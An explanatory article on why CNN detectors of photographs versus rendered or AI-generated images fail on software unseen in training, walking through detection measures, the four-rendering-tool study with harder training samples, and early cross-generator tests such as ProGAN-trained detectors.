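# Why CNN Detectors of Fake Images Fail on Unseen Generators and Rendering Tools, and How Blind Detection Is Tested

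## What blind detection of fake images means

Blind detection of fake images means telling photographs from artificial images made by software whose output the detector was not trained on. Most detectors are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn to recognise patterns in images from labelled examples. A CNN trained on photographs and the output of one piece of software usually separates the two almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls, sometimes to little better than chance, on fakes from other software.

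Wholly artificial images come from two kinds of software. Rendering tools such as V-Ray, Corona and Artlantis compute a picture from a 3D scene. An artist builds the shapes, assigns materials and places lamps, and the program simulates how light travels through the scene to a virtual camera. Image generators are neural networks trained on large image collections that produce new pictures from random numbers, often guided by a text prompt. They come in several designs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network that learns to detect its output. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, and an autoregressive model builds the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it.

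Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their review *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, list camera recording, 3D rendering and AI synthesis as the possible origins of a digital image. They call an image fully AI-generated only if nobody has edited it afterwards, which excludes splices and face swaps. In their scheme, a photograph of a generated picture, whether printed or on a screen, still counts as generated. Many detectors for partial edits look for a mismatch between the altered region and its surroundings. A wholly artificial image has no such mismatch, so a detector has to rely on whatever traces the rendering tool or generator leaves.

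Forensic examiners ask the same question about both kinds of fake. Under *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025), the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence's guidance for forensic laboratories, they determine whether the content of a scene is "true", virtual or altered. The guidance defines computer-generated imagery to include the output of both imaging software and AI generators. The answer can have legal weight. *Creating and Detecting Doctored and Virtual Images* (Farid, 2004) describes a 2002 US Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution does not protect sexual images of an actual minor but does protect computer-generated images of a fictitious one. After that ruling, a case could depend on whether a picture came from a camera.

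Close visual inspection is of limited help in spotting fake images. SWGDE tells examiners to check skin texture, hair, fingers and the places where skin touches skin, but acknowledges that software could in theory produce a single frame of a person that no human would recognise as virtual. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020), 496 people viewed a mix of real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN, a GAN from 2019. They labelled 70.1% of the images correctly, but only 54.0% of the fakes at 256 by 256 pixels, which is little better than chance. Generators have improved a great deal since then.

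### How a CNN detector is trained

A detector is trained on images labeled 0 for real and 1 for fake. In *Learn with Diversity and from Harder Samples*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2020) used 5,040 photographs and about 1,250 rendered images from a single tool, repeating the rendered ones about four times to balance the two classes. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 512 pixels and fed the network squares of 233 by 233 pixels.

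The network analyses an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, between 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 in the network of Quan and colleagues, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the grid's numbers and adds the products. The result is a map with large values wherever the local pattern fits the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so later layers respond to combinations of patterns across larger areas. Pooling steps in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the remaining values into a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image more closely resembles the training fakes.

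Most filters begin as random numbers, and the first scores are worthless. Training corrects them by means of a loss, a number that grows with the error. For an image with label y and score s, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[ y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s) ]

A fake that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a fake that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each number in each filter. Each number then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Quan and colleagues took such a step after every 32 images and went through the training set 300 times, shrinking the steps tenfold after each hundred passes. Only the training images count toward the loss, so the procedure does not reward the network for catching fakes from another tool.

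A score becomes a verdict only once somebody picks a threshold, commonly 0.5. Images that score above it count as fake.

### Why forensic networks look at pixel detail

A photograph and a rendering can show the same kitchen, so the subject of a picture reveals little about its origin. The useful evidence is in how neighbouring pixel values relate. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2017) uses the noise residual, which is what remains of an image after a filter removes its smooth content. The residual contains traces of the processing inside the camera and after it, which the eye can hardly see.

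One of their filters is [1, −3, 3, −1], which they applied to four pixels in a row. On a smooth ramp of brightness such as 10, 20, 30, 40, it gives 10 − 60 + 90 − 40 = 0, so the ramp disappears from the residual. If the third pixel is 32 instead of 30, a difference nobody would notice in the picture, the filter gives 6, and the residual contains only that deviation.

*Universal Image Manipulation Detection using Deep Siamese Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) reports that ordinary CNNs did poorly at spotting manipulated images because they captured the content of the image instead of the forensic evidence. It describes a remedy by Bayar and Stamm, a first layer whose filters can compute only prediction errors, which are the differences between each pixel and the value predicted from its neighbours. *Unifying Semantic Priors and High-Frequency Traces* (September 2026) presents a detector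 that still uses such a layer to remove the image's content, alongside a separate branch that analyses its meaning.

How much hand-built residuals help depends on the amount of training data. Cozzolino and colleagues started a small CNN from weights that reproduce hand-built residual statistics and trained it on only 21,600 image patches to tell untouched patches from ones with light JPEG compression. It was right 92% of the time. A network in the style of Bayar and Stamm, which had to learn its residual filters from the same patches, reached 64%, or 80% with more than twenty times the data. These tests used edited photographs, so they support the use of residuals in forensics generally but do not measure how well residuals help detect renderings or generated faces.

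### Seen sources, unseen sources and the gap between them

The source of a fake image is the rendering tool or image generator that made it. A source is seen if the detector was trained on some of its images, and unseen otherwise. Blind detection is the detection of fakes from an unseen source. Quan and colleagues introduced the problem under that name for rendered images, and Hulzebosch and colleagues call the same setup "model-unaware". The generalisation gap is the difference between a detector's performance on seen and unseen sources. In one test by Quan and colleagues, the error rate was 1.56% on the training tool and 10.39% on another.

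The definition restricts only the fake images, so the test photographs may come from the same collections as the training photographs, as they did in Quan and colleagues' experiments.

What counts as a separate source of images is partly a matter of convention. StyleGAN has a setting called truncation, which trades variety for image quality. Hulzebosch and colleagues treated images made at a different truncation as a cross-model test, although the generator was otherwise the same. They used a separate category for a generator trained on different photographs. Calling a test blind therefore doesn't specify how much the test source differs from the training source.

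### An older meaning of "blind"

Image forensics already used "blind" in a different sense. Columbia University's *Further Details on Passive-blind Image Splicing Detection*, a project page from 2004, contrasts active and passive-blind ways of checking an image. In the active approach, the camera or publisher embeds a watermark or computes a signature at the outset, and the recipient later verifies it. This requires a secure camera and an algorithm shared by both ends, and the watermark reduces image quality somewhat. The passive-blind approach needs no such preparation. The examiner has only the image itself, usually without the original for comparison.

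The Columbia researchers relied on the traces that real imaging devices leave in images, such as lens distortion and sensor noise, and on the physical behaviour of light in real scenes. Their classifier for spliced image blocks reached 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two meanings are independent. A CNN that works from pixels alone is always blind in Columbia's sense. But if its training and test fakes both come from V-Ray, the test is not blind detection as Quan and colleagues define it. Their newer definition concerns the contents of the training set, not watermarks.

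### The measures

Six measures recur in this literature, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a detector scores 100 real and 100 fake images, with a threshold of 0.5. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the images are 4 real, 70 fake, 16 real, 30 fake and 80 real. Only the first 74 images score above the threshold.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of real images above the threshold | 4% |
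| Miss rate | Share of fakes below the threshold | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracy on real images (96%) and on fakes (70%) | 83% |
| Half total error rate (HTER) | Mean of the false alarm rate and the miss rate | 17% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Share of all real–fake pairs in which the fake has the higher score | 0.91 |
| Average precision (AP) | For each fake, the share of fakes among all images scoring at least as high, averaged over the fakes | 0.83 |

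HTER is one minus balanced accuracy, and it equals the overall error rate when there are equal numbers of real and fake images. Quan and colleagues report HTER. Hulzebosch and colleagues report accuracy on real and fake images separately, which exposes a detector that labels everything real, because it scores 100% on real images and 0% on fakes. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

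AUC and AP depend on the order of the scores and need no threshold. AUC is the fraction of fake-real pairs in which the fake scores higher. With 100 fakes and 100 real images, there are 10,000 pairs. Each of the 70 higher-scoring fakes outscores 96 real images, which makes 6,720 pairs, and each of the 30 lower-scoring fakes outscores 80, which makes 2,400. The total is 9,120 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.91. Random scores would give about 0.5.

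For each fake, take the share of images that are fake from the top of the list down to that one. AP is the mean of these shares. The first fake is in fifth place, behind four real images, so its share is 1/5. The seventieth fake has a share of 70/74 and the last one 100/120, and the mean over all hundred is 0.83. Real images at the top of the list lower AP a lot. If those four had scored just below the 70 fakes but still above the threshold, AP would be 0.94, and the first four measures in the table would be the same.

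Changing the threshold has the opposite effect. Lowering it below the scores of the 30 missed fakes brings the miss rate to zero, the false alarm rate to 20% and HTER down to 10%, but leaves AUC and AP unchanged.

### Why the blind case is the ordinary one

New sources of fake images appear faster than anyone can collect examples from them. OpenAI released the generator described in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) on 8 September and a successor eight weeks later. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion images a week. Smaller models are far more numerous. *Community Forensics* (2024) drew on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that lists thousands of text-to-image generators. Many of those are adaptations of one popular model, Stable Diffusion, so they are unlikely to pose thousands of entirely different problems. Rendered images raise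 the same difficulty, since studios customise their tools and, as Quan and colleagues point out, new ones keep arriving.

Xu and colleagues explain why retraining a detector on each new generator is not enough. Collecting images from so many customised models costs too much, and companies offer some of the most important generators only through restricted commercial services. Operators who retrain promptly still face what the paper calls a "zero-day" window, from a generator's release until a retrained detector is ready. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, write that the generator fingerprints detectors memorise "quickly become obsolete", so they test their own detector on 14 generators that supplied none of its training images.

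The examiner seldom knows which source to suspect. A file's metadata may name the device or program that made it, but SWGDE warns that metadata can be limited, absent or altered. *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) calls detection "a rather simple task" on good-quality images when one can ensure that they come from the generators used in training, but few people outside a laboratory can ensure that. One exception is an investigator who finds the 3D scene files on a seized computer and so knows the rendering tool. A detector trained on that one tool would then be the sensible choice.

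## The test with four rendering tools

Early CNN detectors of rendered images had an easier task than blind detection, because their test fakes came from the same sources as their training fakes. Rahmouni, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Computer Graphics from Natural Images Using Convolution Neural Networks*, collected 1,800 screenshots from five video games and 1,800 photographs from RAISE, a public archive of raw camera files. They scored each 100-by-100-pixel square of a picture and combined the scores, which classified 93.2% of the pictures correctly. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Computer-generated Graphics from Natural Images*, reached 100% on the same pictures by putting three fixed high-pass filters, which remove smooth content and keep fine detail, ahead of the trainable layers. Without those filters, accuracy was about 93%.

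Quan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Natural and Computer-Generated Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used more varied pictures: 800 renderings from 40 websites about 3D graphics and 795 photographs from Google's image search. Their network was also right on 93.2% of full-size images. They randomly chose three quarters of the pictures for training, so renderings from one website could end up on both sides of the split. None of the three studies kept a tool or a game out of training, so their scores don't measure accuracy on unseen sources.

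### Four tools and two photo archives

For a 2020 test, Quan and colleagues downloaded renderings from the online galleries of four commercial tools: 1,620 images each for Artlantis and Autodesk, 1,593 for Corona and 1,579 for V-Ray. For each tool they set aside 360 random images for testing and trained on the rest.

The RAISE archive supplied 4,700 photographs, and VISION, a collection from 35 mobile devices, supplied 3,500. The gallery renderings had many sizes and levels of compression, whereas the RAISE files were large and uncompressed. The researchers resized each RAISE photograph so that its shorter side had one of seven lengths between 500 and 3,000 pixels, chosen at random, and saved it as a JPEG with a random quality between 70 and 100. VISION holds four versions of each picture: the original, two that have passed through Facebook at different qualities, and one that has passed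 through WhatsApp. The researchers picked one version of each at random. They used 5,040 of the resulting 8,200 photographs for training, 360 for each tool's test, and the remaining 1,720 to choose the final network.

The study compared three networks. YaoNet is Yao and colleagues' design, changed to accept colour images. Quan and colleagues built NcgNet in 2018, and ENet is a new network based on it. The researchers trained each network on one tool at a time, then ran it on all four tests, each with 360 photographs and 360 renderings. The network scored ten crops of every test image (the centre, the four corners and the mirror image of each) and classified the image by the average score. The researchers trained each network five times and reported the mean HTER.

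These are the error rates of ENet after normal training, in percent. Each row is a training tool and each column a test tool.

| Trained on | Artlantis | Autodesk | Corona | V-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artlantis | 1.31 | 10.06 | 14.58 | 11.86 |
| Autodesk | 10.39 | 1.56 | 7.67 | 13.39 |
| Corona | 16.08 | 7.92 | 1.50 | 7.78 |
| V-Ray | 11.58 | 9.97 | 4.53 | 1.25 |

ENet has a mean error of 1.4% when tested on the tool it was trained on and 10.5% over the twelve blind combinations, a generalisation gap of about nine points. Even the mildest blind case, training on V-Ray and testing on Corona, has more than three times the error of training and testing on V-Ray.

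The size of the gap depends on the pair of tools. Detectors transfer badly between Artlantis and Corona in both directions, at 14.58% and 16.08%, but fairly well in both directions between Corona and V-Ray. Quan and colleagues suspect that each tool leaves its own subtle traces, for example in how it uses colour and how its simulated light interacts with materials.

The older networks did worse. YaoNet, trained on Autodesk, had an error of 28.14% on Artlantis, although the design it came from had scored 100% on game screenshots.

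### From the error rate to the number of missed fakes

At an HTER of 14.58%, the detector misses roughly two in seven fakes, because HTER averages the rate of missed fakes with the rate of false alarms. The photographs in all four tests come from the same pool, so replacing Artlantis renderings with Corona renderings should barely change the false alarm rate, and almost all of the extra error should be missed fakes.

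Quan and colleagues do not report the two rates separately, but their figures narrow them down. The ENet trained on Artlantis has an HTER of 1.31% on its own tool, so its false alarm rate there cannot exceed 2.62%. Suppose that it is 1%. For Corona this gives:

miss rate = 2 × 14.58% − 1% ≈ 28%

About 101 of the 360 Corona renderings would then pass as photographs. The assumed false alarm rate matters little, because rates of 0% and 2.62% give miss rates of 29% and 27%. The same calculation for YaoNet, trained on Autodesk and tested on Artlantis, gives a miss rate between 47% and 56%, so the detector is of little use on Artlantis renderings even if it rarely flags a real photograph as fake.

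A test with 360 fakes also has sampling error. If the true miss rate is 28%, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72 / 360), or about 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 33%. HTER halves the miss rate, so its standard error is about 1.2 points. The difference between 1.31% and 14.58% is far larger than sampling error would explain, but the difference between 7.67% (Autodesk to Corona) and 7.92% (Corona to Autodesk) is too small to distinguish from it.

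Averaging over five runs does not reduce this error, because each run uses the same 360 test images. It only reduces the variation caused by random starting weights. The formula also treats the images as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if a gallery contains several views of one scene or many pictures by one artist. A random split could then also put closely related images in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the results on the seen tool.

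### The two branches of ENet

ENet begins with two parallel branches that receive the same colour image. One starts with 30 randomly initialised filters that change during training. The other starts with 30 fixed filters from the Spatial Rich Model, a set of high-pass filters designed to find messages hidden in images. ENet applies the fixed filters to the red, green and blue channels separately, which yields 90 filtered maps.

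Three more layers process the output of each branch without pooling, to preserve small pixel differences. ENet then joins the branches and uses six more layers to classify the image.

The design is meant to give the network more varied evidence. Quan and colleagues found that the branches do respond to different levels of detail. The fixed filters respond to the finest detail, while many of the learned filters respond to an intermediate range and a few of them to fairly smooth content.

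The researchers also trained variants of ENet on Autodesk, widening the remaining layers whenever they removed a branch. The table gives the mean error on the three unseen tools.

| First layer | Error on Autodesk (%) | Mean error on unseen tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filters only | 2.00 | 13.81 |
| Fixed filters only | 2.00 | 10.64 |
| Two branches, both learned | 2.28 | 14.40 |
| Learned and fixed branches (ENet) | 1.56 | 10.48 |

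Nearly all of the improvement on unseen tools comes from the fixed filters. Adding the learned branch to them lowered the blind error by 0.16 points, which is well within the sampling error. Two learned branches did no better than one, so the improvement does not come simply from having two branches.

The fixed filters do not help in every network, though. When the researchers put them at the start of NcgNet, the error on Corona fell from 12.78% to 8.97%, but the error on Artlantis rose from 16.61% to 17.97%. In 2018, Quan and colleagues had found that forcing NcgNet's first layer to learn high-pass filters lowered its accuracy by about three points. That experiment used a random split, so it measured performance on familiar kinds of source. A filter that discards useful evidence about familiar fakes may still help with unfamiliar ones, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to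 show whether this is so.

### Harder training samples

After normal training, ENet still missed many fakes that resembled photographs more closely than its training fakes did. Quan and colleagues therefore made such images from their existing training data. They labelled all of these images as fake and continued training to move the boundary between the classes closer to the photographs. They made these harder samples in two ways, neither of which uses images from an unseen tool.

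One way is to blend a photograph with a rendered image, pixel by pixel:

blend = α · photograph + (1 − α) · rendering

If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 100 in the rendering, an α of 0.1 gives a blended value of 110. The researchers began at 0.1 and raised α in steps to 0.9, then to 0.99, pairing the images at random each time. A blend at 0.5 looks like a double exposure. A blend at 0.99 looks almost exactly like the photograph but is still labeled "fake".

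Blending does not depend on what the network has learned so far, so some blends land far on the photographic side of the boundary. Training on them pushes the network to classify real-looking material as fake. When the researchers plotted YaoNet's internal features, many blends lay among the photographs.

The other way uses the network itself to alter rendered images. Backpropagation can calculate how the loss changes with each input pixel, as well as with each filter weight. The researchers used this to change a rendered image in steps too small to see, until the network was nearly undecided about it. Attackers use the same method to fool image classifiers, and the altered images are called adversarial examples. The researchers used them as training data with the correct label.

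One step of the method is:

new image = old image − β · mask · sign(gradient)

The gradient belongs to the loss for the wrong answer, "real", so subtracting it makes the image look more real to the network. The step size β is a single grey level out of 255. The mask is a random pattern of zeros and ones that leaves most pixel values alone. The full procedure for one rendering runs as follows:

1. Start with a mask that blocks each pixel value with a probability of 96%, so about 4% of the values can change per step.
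2. Take up to 200 steps and check the score after each. Stop if the score falls below 0.5, the point where the network would call the image real, and go back one step.
3. Keep the image if its score is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is close to the boundary but still on the fake side.
4. Otherwise return to the original rendering, block more pixels so that each step has a smaller effect, and try again.

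The mask matters because a full step can move an image confidently classified as fake past the target range. Of 5,040 Corona training images, all but two ended up in that range, and those two had started on the wrong side of the boundary. In four examples shown in the paper, no pixel value changed by more than four levels out of 255, and the edited renderings look the same as the originals.

Training then continues in rounds, at most 10 with blends and 20 with nudged images. In each round the researchers add a batch of new samples to the training set and train the network further. Over the rounds the network gets better at catching difficult fakes but also misclassifies more photographs as fake, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing which version to keep.

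Their rule uses only the 1,720 spare photographs and no renderings, so the choice of network stays blind to the test tools. From the second half of training onwards, they measured the false alarm rate on these photographs after each round. Of the versions below 4%, they chose the one with the highest rate. The paper doesn't explain this choice at length, but a higher false alarm rate suggests that the boundary has moved closer to the photographs, where fakes from unseen tools are likely to lie. The 4% threshold limits how many photographs are wrongly flagged.

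### What the harder samples gained and cost

The next table averages the published results over the four seen and the twelve blind combinations. All figures are HTER in percent.

| Network | Normal, seen | Normal, unseen | Blends, seen | Blends, unseen | Nudged, seen | Nudged, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaoNet | 4.14 | 16.55 | 4.26 | 13.61 | 3.40 | 10.93 |
| NcgNet | 2.99 | 13.43 | 3.23 | 9.74 | 2.98 | 9.30 |
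| ENet | 1.41 | 10.48 | 2.58 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 5.68 |

Nudged images lowered the blind error in all 36 combinations of network, training tool and unseen test tool. Blends lowered it in 35, all except YaoNet trained on Corona and tested on V-Ray, where the error rose from 9.14% to 10.53%. For ENet, the difference between the two methods' average blind errors was small compared with the sampling error. For YaoNet, the nudged images were clearly better.

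When ENet was trained only on Artlantis, using nudged images lowered its error on Corona from 14.58% to 7.28% but raised its error on Artlantis from 1.31% to 2.75%. If its false alarm rate rose to nearly 4%, the limit in the selection rule, then it missed about 11% of the Corona renderings instead of 28%. That would mean up to 300 more false alarms per 10,000 genuine photographs.

Mixup, a common training technique, also blends pairs of training images, but it blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 30% rendering counts as 30% fake. ENet trained with mixup had a mean blind error of 10.67%, no better than with normal training. The method's benefit therefore seems to come from labeling blended images as fake, which moves the boundary, and not from the variety that blending adds.

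It is unclear how much of this gain would come from lowering the original ENet's threshold until it flagged 4% of the photographs as fake, which would also catch more Corona fakes. Quan and colleagues report neither that comparison nor the AUC. Their results show that the new networks make fewer errors at the standard threshold, but not whether they rank the images better or have in effect only shifted the cut-off.

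### Blurring and colour transfer

On one modern graphics card, normal training of ENet took 347 minutes, and the extra rounds with nudged images took another 325. In *Simple Methods for Improving the Forensic Classification*, Bouhamidi and Wang (2024) looked for a faster remedy using the same network and the same four sets of images. They knew of only one earlier study, from 2020, dedicated to unseen rendering tools.

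They changed the training images in two ways. First, they slightly blurred half of them with a small filter of random strength. They reasoned that fine detail often reflects how a file was saved or processed, which is unrelated to whether a camera took the picture. Blurring weakens those traces, so the network has to learn from other evidence.

The other change transfers the colours of a photograph to a rendering without altering the scene. The method converts both pictures to a colour space with one lightness channel and two colour channels, then adjusts each channel of the rendering to match the mean and spread of the same channel in the photograph. Suppose the rendering's lightness has a mean of 60 and a spread of 10, and the photograph's has a mean of 40 and a spread of 20. A rendered pixel with a lightness of 70 lies one spread above the mean, so it becomes 40 + 20 = 60. Half of the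 pairs in each batch received this change.

With both changes, the average accuracy of the network trained on Artlantis rose from 90.55% to 95.21% across all four tests, including the one on Artlantis itself. On the three unseen tools alone, accuracy rose from 87.83% to 94.40%, while on Artlantis it fell from 98.69% to 97.64%. The published average understates the improvement in blind detection and doesn't show the drop on Artlantis. For each of the four training tools, the table lists ENet's accuracy on the unseen tools and on the training tool separately.

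| Training of ENet | Mean error, seen tool (%) | Mean error, unseen tools (%) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.41 | 10.48 | none |
| With nudged images | 2.25 | 5.68 | 325 minutes |
| With blurring and colour transfer | 2.36 | 4.64 | 9 minutes |

Blurring produced most of the improvement when the training tool was Autodesk or Corona. Adding random noise, an alternative way of hiding file history, lowered the average for three of the four training tools. The researchers also had the network classify four parts of each image as well as the whole. Combined with blurring and colour transfer, this gave the best result for V-Ray, an average of 97.19%, but on its own it lowered the average for Artlantis to 87.47%.

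The one-point lead over the 2020 method is less certain than the saving in time. Almost every accuracy that Bouhamidi and Wang report for their own methods corresponds to a whole number of images out of 720, which suggests a single training run per result, whereas the 2020 figures are means of five runs. Bouhamidi and Wang also compared eight recipes on the same test images that they used to report the gain, so their preference for blurring plus colour transfer relied on results from tools that were meant to be unseen. The main finding does not depend on that choice, because they reported the results for all eight recipes and blurring alone helped with every training tool.

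They also measured how the detector's accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With only 504 training images, the average accuracy over the four tests fell to between 73% and 79%, depending on the training tool. Blurring, colour transfer and judging image parts together raised it to between 82% and 87%. Before these changes, the detector trained on Artlantis images reached only 86.94% on Artlantis itself, so with so few images an unfamiliar tool is no longer the only problem.

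### What the test leaves open

The training and test photographs come from the same two archives, RAISE and VISION, so the false alarm rates of about 1% apply only to pictures from those archives after the researchers' own resizing and compression. RAISE is particularly narrow because four photographers took its pictures with three cameras (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Joint Learning of Deep Texture and High-Frequency Features for Computer-Generated Image Detection*).

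Xu and colleagues changed both the photographs and the fakes between training and testing. They trained detectors on game screenshots and on photographs almost entirely from RAISE, then tested them on renderings and photographs from across the internet. NcgNet fell from 94.33% to 70.23%, and the network of Rahmouni and colleagues from 88.50% to 58.37%. Xu and colleagues' own detector fell least, from 97.42% to 87.64%.

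NcgNet's accuracy dropped to around 70% on both the real images and the fakes. Its false alarm rate therefore rose from about 5% or 6% to roughly 30%, and the unfamiliar photographs must be the cause, since only real images can produce false alarms. ENet was not part of that comparison and might do better, but the result undermines any assumption that the 1% false alarm rate would hold for photographs from other sources. The 2020 matrix cannot be used to test that assumption.

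The range of tools is narrow too. Artlantis, Autodesk's renderer, Corona and V-Ray are all commercial products, and the researchers collected the images by March 2020 from galleries where vendors show realistic work. The matrix contains no images from custom studio software, game engines or later versions of the same tools. Each experiment also trains on a single tool, but an examiner with images from all four would probably pool them. The study does not show how much of the gap would remain after training on three tools and testing on the fourth.

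Detection is harder on a broader mixture of tools, even without a blind test. Xi, Lin and Luo (2022), in *Dual Stream Computer-Generated Image Detection Network Based on Channel Joint and Softpool*, retested a ten-layer network by Quan, apparently ENet, that combines raw and filtered colour channels. On a random split of images from more than 50 rendering programs, it classified 92.8% correctly. Its 7.2% error rate is about five times ENet's average on a single tool seen in training. Part of the difference is probably because Xi and colleagues used only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each image.

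Old image collections become less useful as rendering improves, and some become unavailable. Rahmouni and colleagues had already rejected a widely used 2004 set from Columbia University because its renderings no longer resembled current ones. Mehta, Sagar and Kumari (2025), in *Swin Transformer for Robust CGI Images Detection*, still included it, but broken links left them with 43 of its 800 renderings. They report accuracies of 97% to 99% for a Swin Transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to each other instead of relying only on local filters. Another of their three collections, CiFAKE, consists of AI-generated pictures, although one of their tables lists it as the output of 3D rendering engines. High scores on this mixture are weak evidence of how well the network detects rendered images. They also do not update the four-tool matrix, which would require fresh images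 from several named tools, with at least one kept out of training.

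## Tests with image generators, from ProGAN to the models of 2026

In the same kind of test, early detectors of generated images did far worse than detectors of rendered images. Quan and colleagues' ENet caught roughly 70% of the fakes in its worst pairing of rendering tools, but the first detectors of generated images often caught almost none from an unseen generator.

### Near-chance results between early generators

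*ForensicTransfer* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2018) compared five existing CNN detectors, including Bayar and Stamm's network, Rahmouni and colleagues' network for computer graphics, and Xception, a large general-purpose network. The researchers collected 30,000 images for each of five generators, then trained each detector on one generator's images and tested it on another's.

All five detectors scored between 88% and 100% on the generator they had trained on, but between 44% and 63% on the unseen one. The clearest case was training on StarGAN and testing on Glow. Both alter faces, but Glow is not a GAN, and all five detectors scored 50.0% on it. The real faces in both tests came from the same collection, so the detectors presumably still accepted them as real. If so, a score of 50% means they also accepted nearly every Glow image.

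As a remedy, the same paper proposes a network that compresses the noise residual of an image into a short code and rebuilds the residual from that code. One half of the code is meant to respond only to real images and the other half only to fakes, and the network classifies an image by which half responds more strongly. Its accuracy on the unseen generators was between 82% and 91%. Training on a second generator also helped. Accuracy on CycleGAN, which turns horses into zebras or summer into winter, was 77.3% after training on StarGAN and 83.7% after training on Glow, but 92.3% after training on both.

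Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, trained an ordinary CNN on CycleGAN images. It scored 65.1% on StarGAN and 59.4% on GauGAN, which paints a scene from a map of labelled regions. They also trained a version on each image's frequency spectrum instead of its pixels. The spectrum shows how much fine and coarse detail an image contains. This version scored 100% on StarGAN and 50.3% on GauGAN. Zhang and colleagues point out that StarGAN's generator is built much like CycleGAN's, while GauGAN's is very different.

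Scores also depended on what the pictures showed. The pixel-based detector scored 99.2% on horses after training on real and generated horses, but averaged 81.2% over all 14 kinds of CycleGAN picture.

### One training generator and eleven test generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, reported much better transfer with a standard network, ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it further on the output of a single generator design, ProGAN, a GAN from 2018. They deliberately used only one design because people running a detector don't know which generators will come next.

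The training set has 720,000 images. The fakes come from 20 ProGAN models, each of which produces one kind of object, such as cats, buses or sofas. Each kind has 36,000 images, half of them photographs and half fakes.

The tests covered eleven generators. ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN make pictures from random numbers, while CycleGAN, StarGAN and GauGAN transform an input. CRN and IMLE turn maps of labelled regions into street scenes without GAN training. SITD brightens photographs taken in the dark, SAN enlarges small photographs and fills in the missing detail (super-resolution), and DeepFake swaps faces in videos. For each generator, the researchers added an equal number of real images from its training data and prepared them in the same way. For CRN and IMLE, the "real" images came from the video game GTA, so the detector had to distinguish a neural network's output from renderings rather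 than photographs.

### Blurring, compression and more kinds of object

Wang and colleagues altered some of the training images at random, a technique called data augmentation. Each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and an independent 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG, with the strength chosen at random each time. A milder version lowered both chances to 10%. They did not alter the test images.

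The table gives the AP on each unseen generator, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. AP on ProGAN was 100 throughout.

| Test generator | No augmentation | Blur only | JPEG only | Both, 50% | Both, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
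| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| IMLE | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SITD | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| SAN (super-resolution) | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Mean of all eleven | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Augmentation at 50% raised AP on BigGAN from 72.2 to 88.2 and on GauGAN from 67.0 to 98.1, but lowered it on super-resolution from 93.6 to 63.9 and on face swaps from 98.2 to 66.3. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled, mean AP rose by only 0.7 points. JPEG compression alone gave the highest mean.

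A plausible cause of the loss on super-resolution is that SAN starts from a real photograph and adds only fine detail, which a network trained on blurred images ignores. That test also has only 440 images. Wang and colleagues found no clear reason for the loss on face swaps. Blurring alone had helped with every rendering tool in Bouhamidi and Wang's test, but here it cut the AP on CRN and IMLE by more than 20 points.

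Augmentation also helped when the researchers blurred or compressed the test images, a result the table doesn't show. The detector trained without augmentation got worse on every generator, and the one trained with both kinds held up best or nearly best in most cases.

Training on more kinds of object improved detection up to a point. With both augmentations at 50%, the mean AP was 81.3 with two kinds of object, 85.4 with four, 87.9 with eight, 91.4 with sixteen and 90.8 with all twenty. Adding categories also added images, so Wang and colleagues ran a separate test in which they kept all twenty categories and cut the number of images. With 72,000 training images, a tenth of the full set, the mean AP was 81.3 when the images came from two categories and 87.8 when they came from all twenty.

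Accuracy was lower than AP. With the 10% version and the threshold from training, accuracy on the ten unseen generators averaged 78% and ranged from 50.5% on super-resolution to 91.7% on StarGAN.

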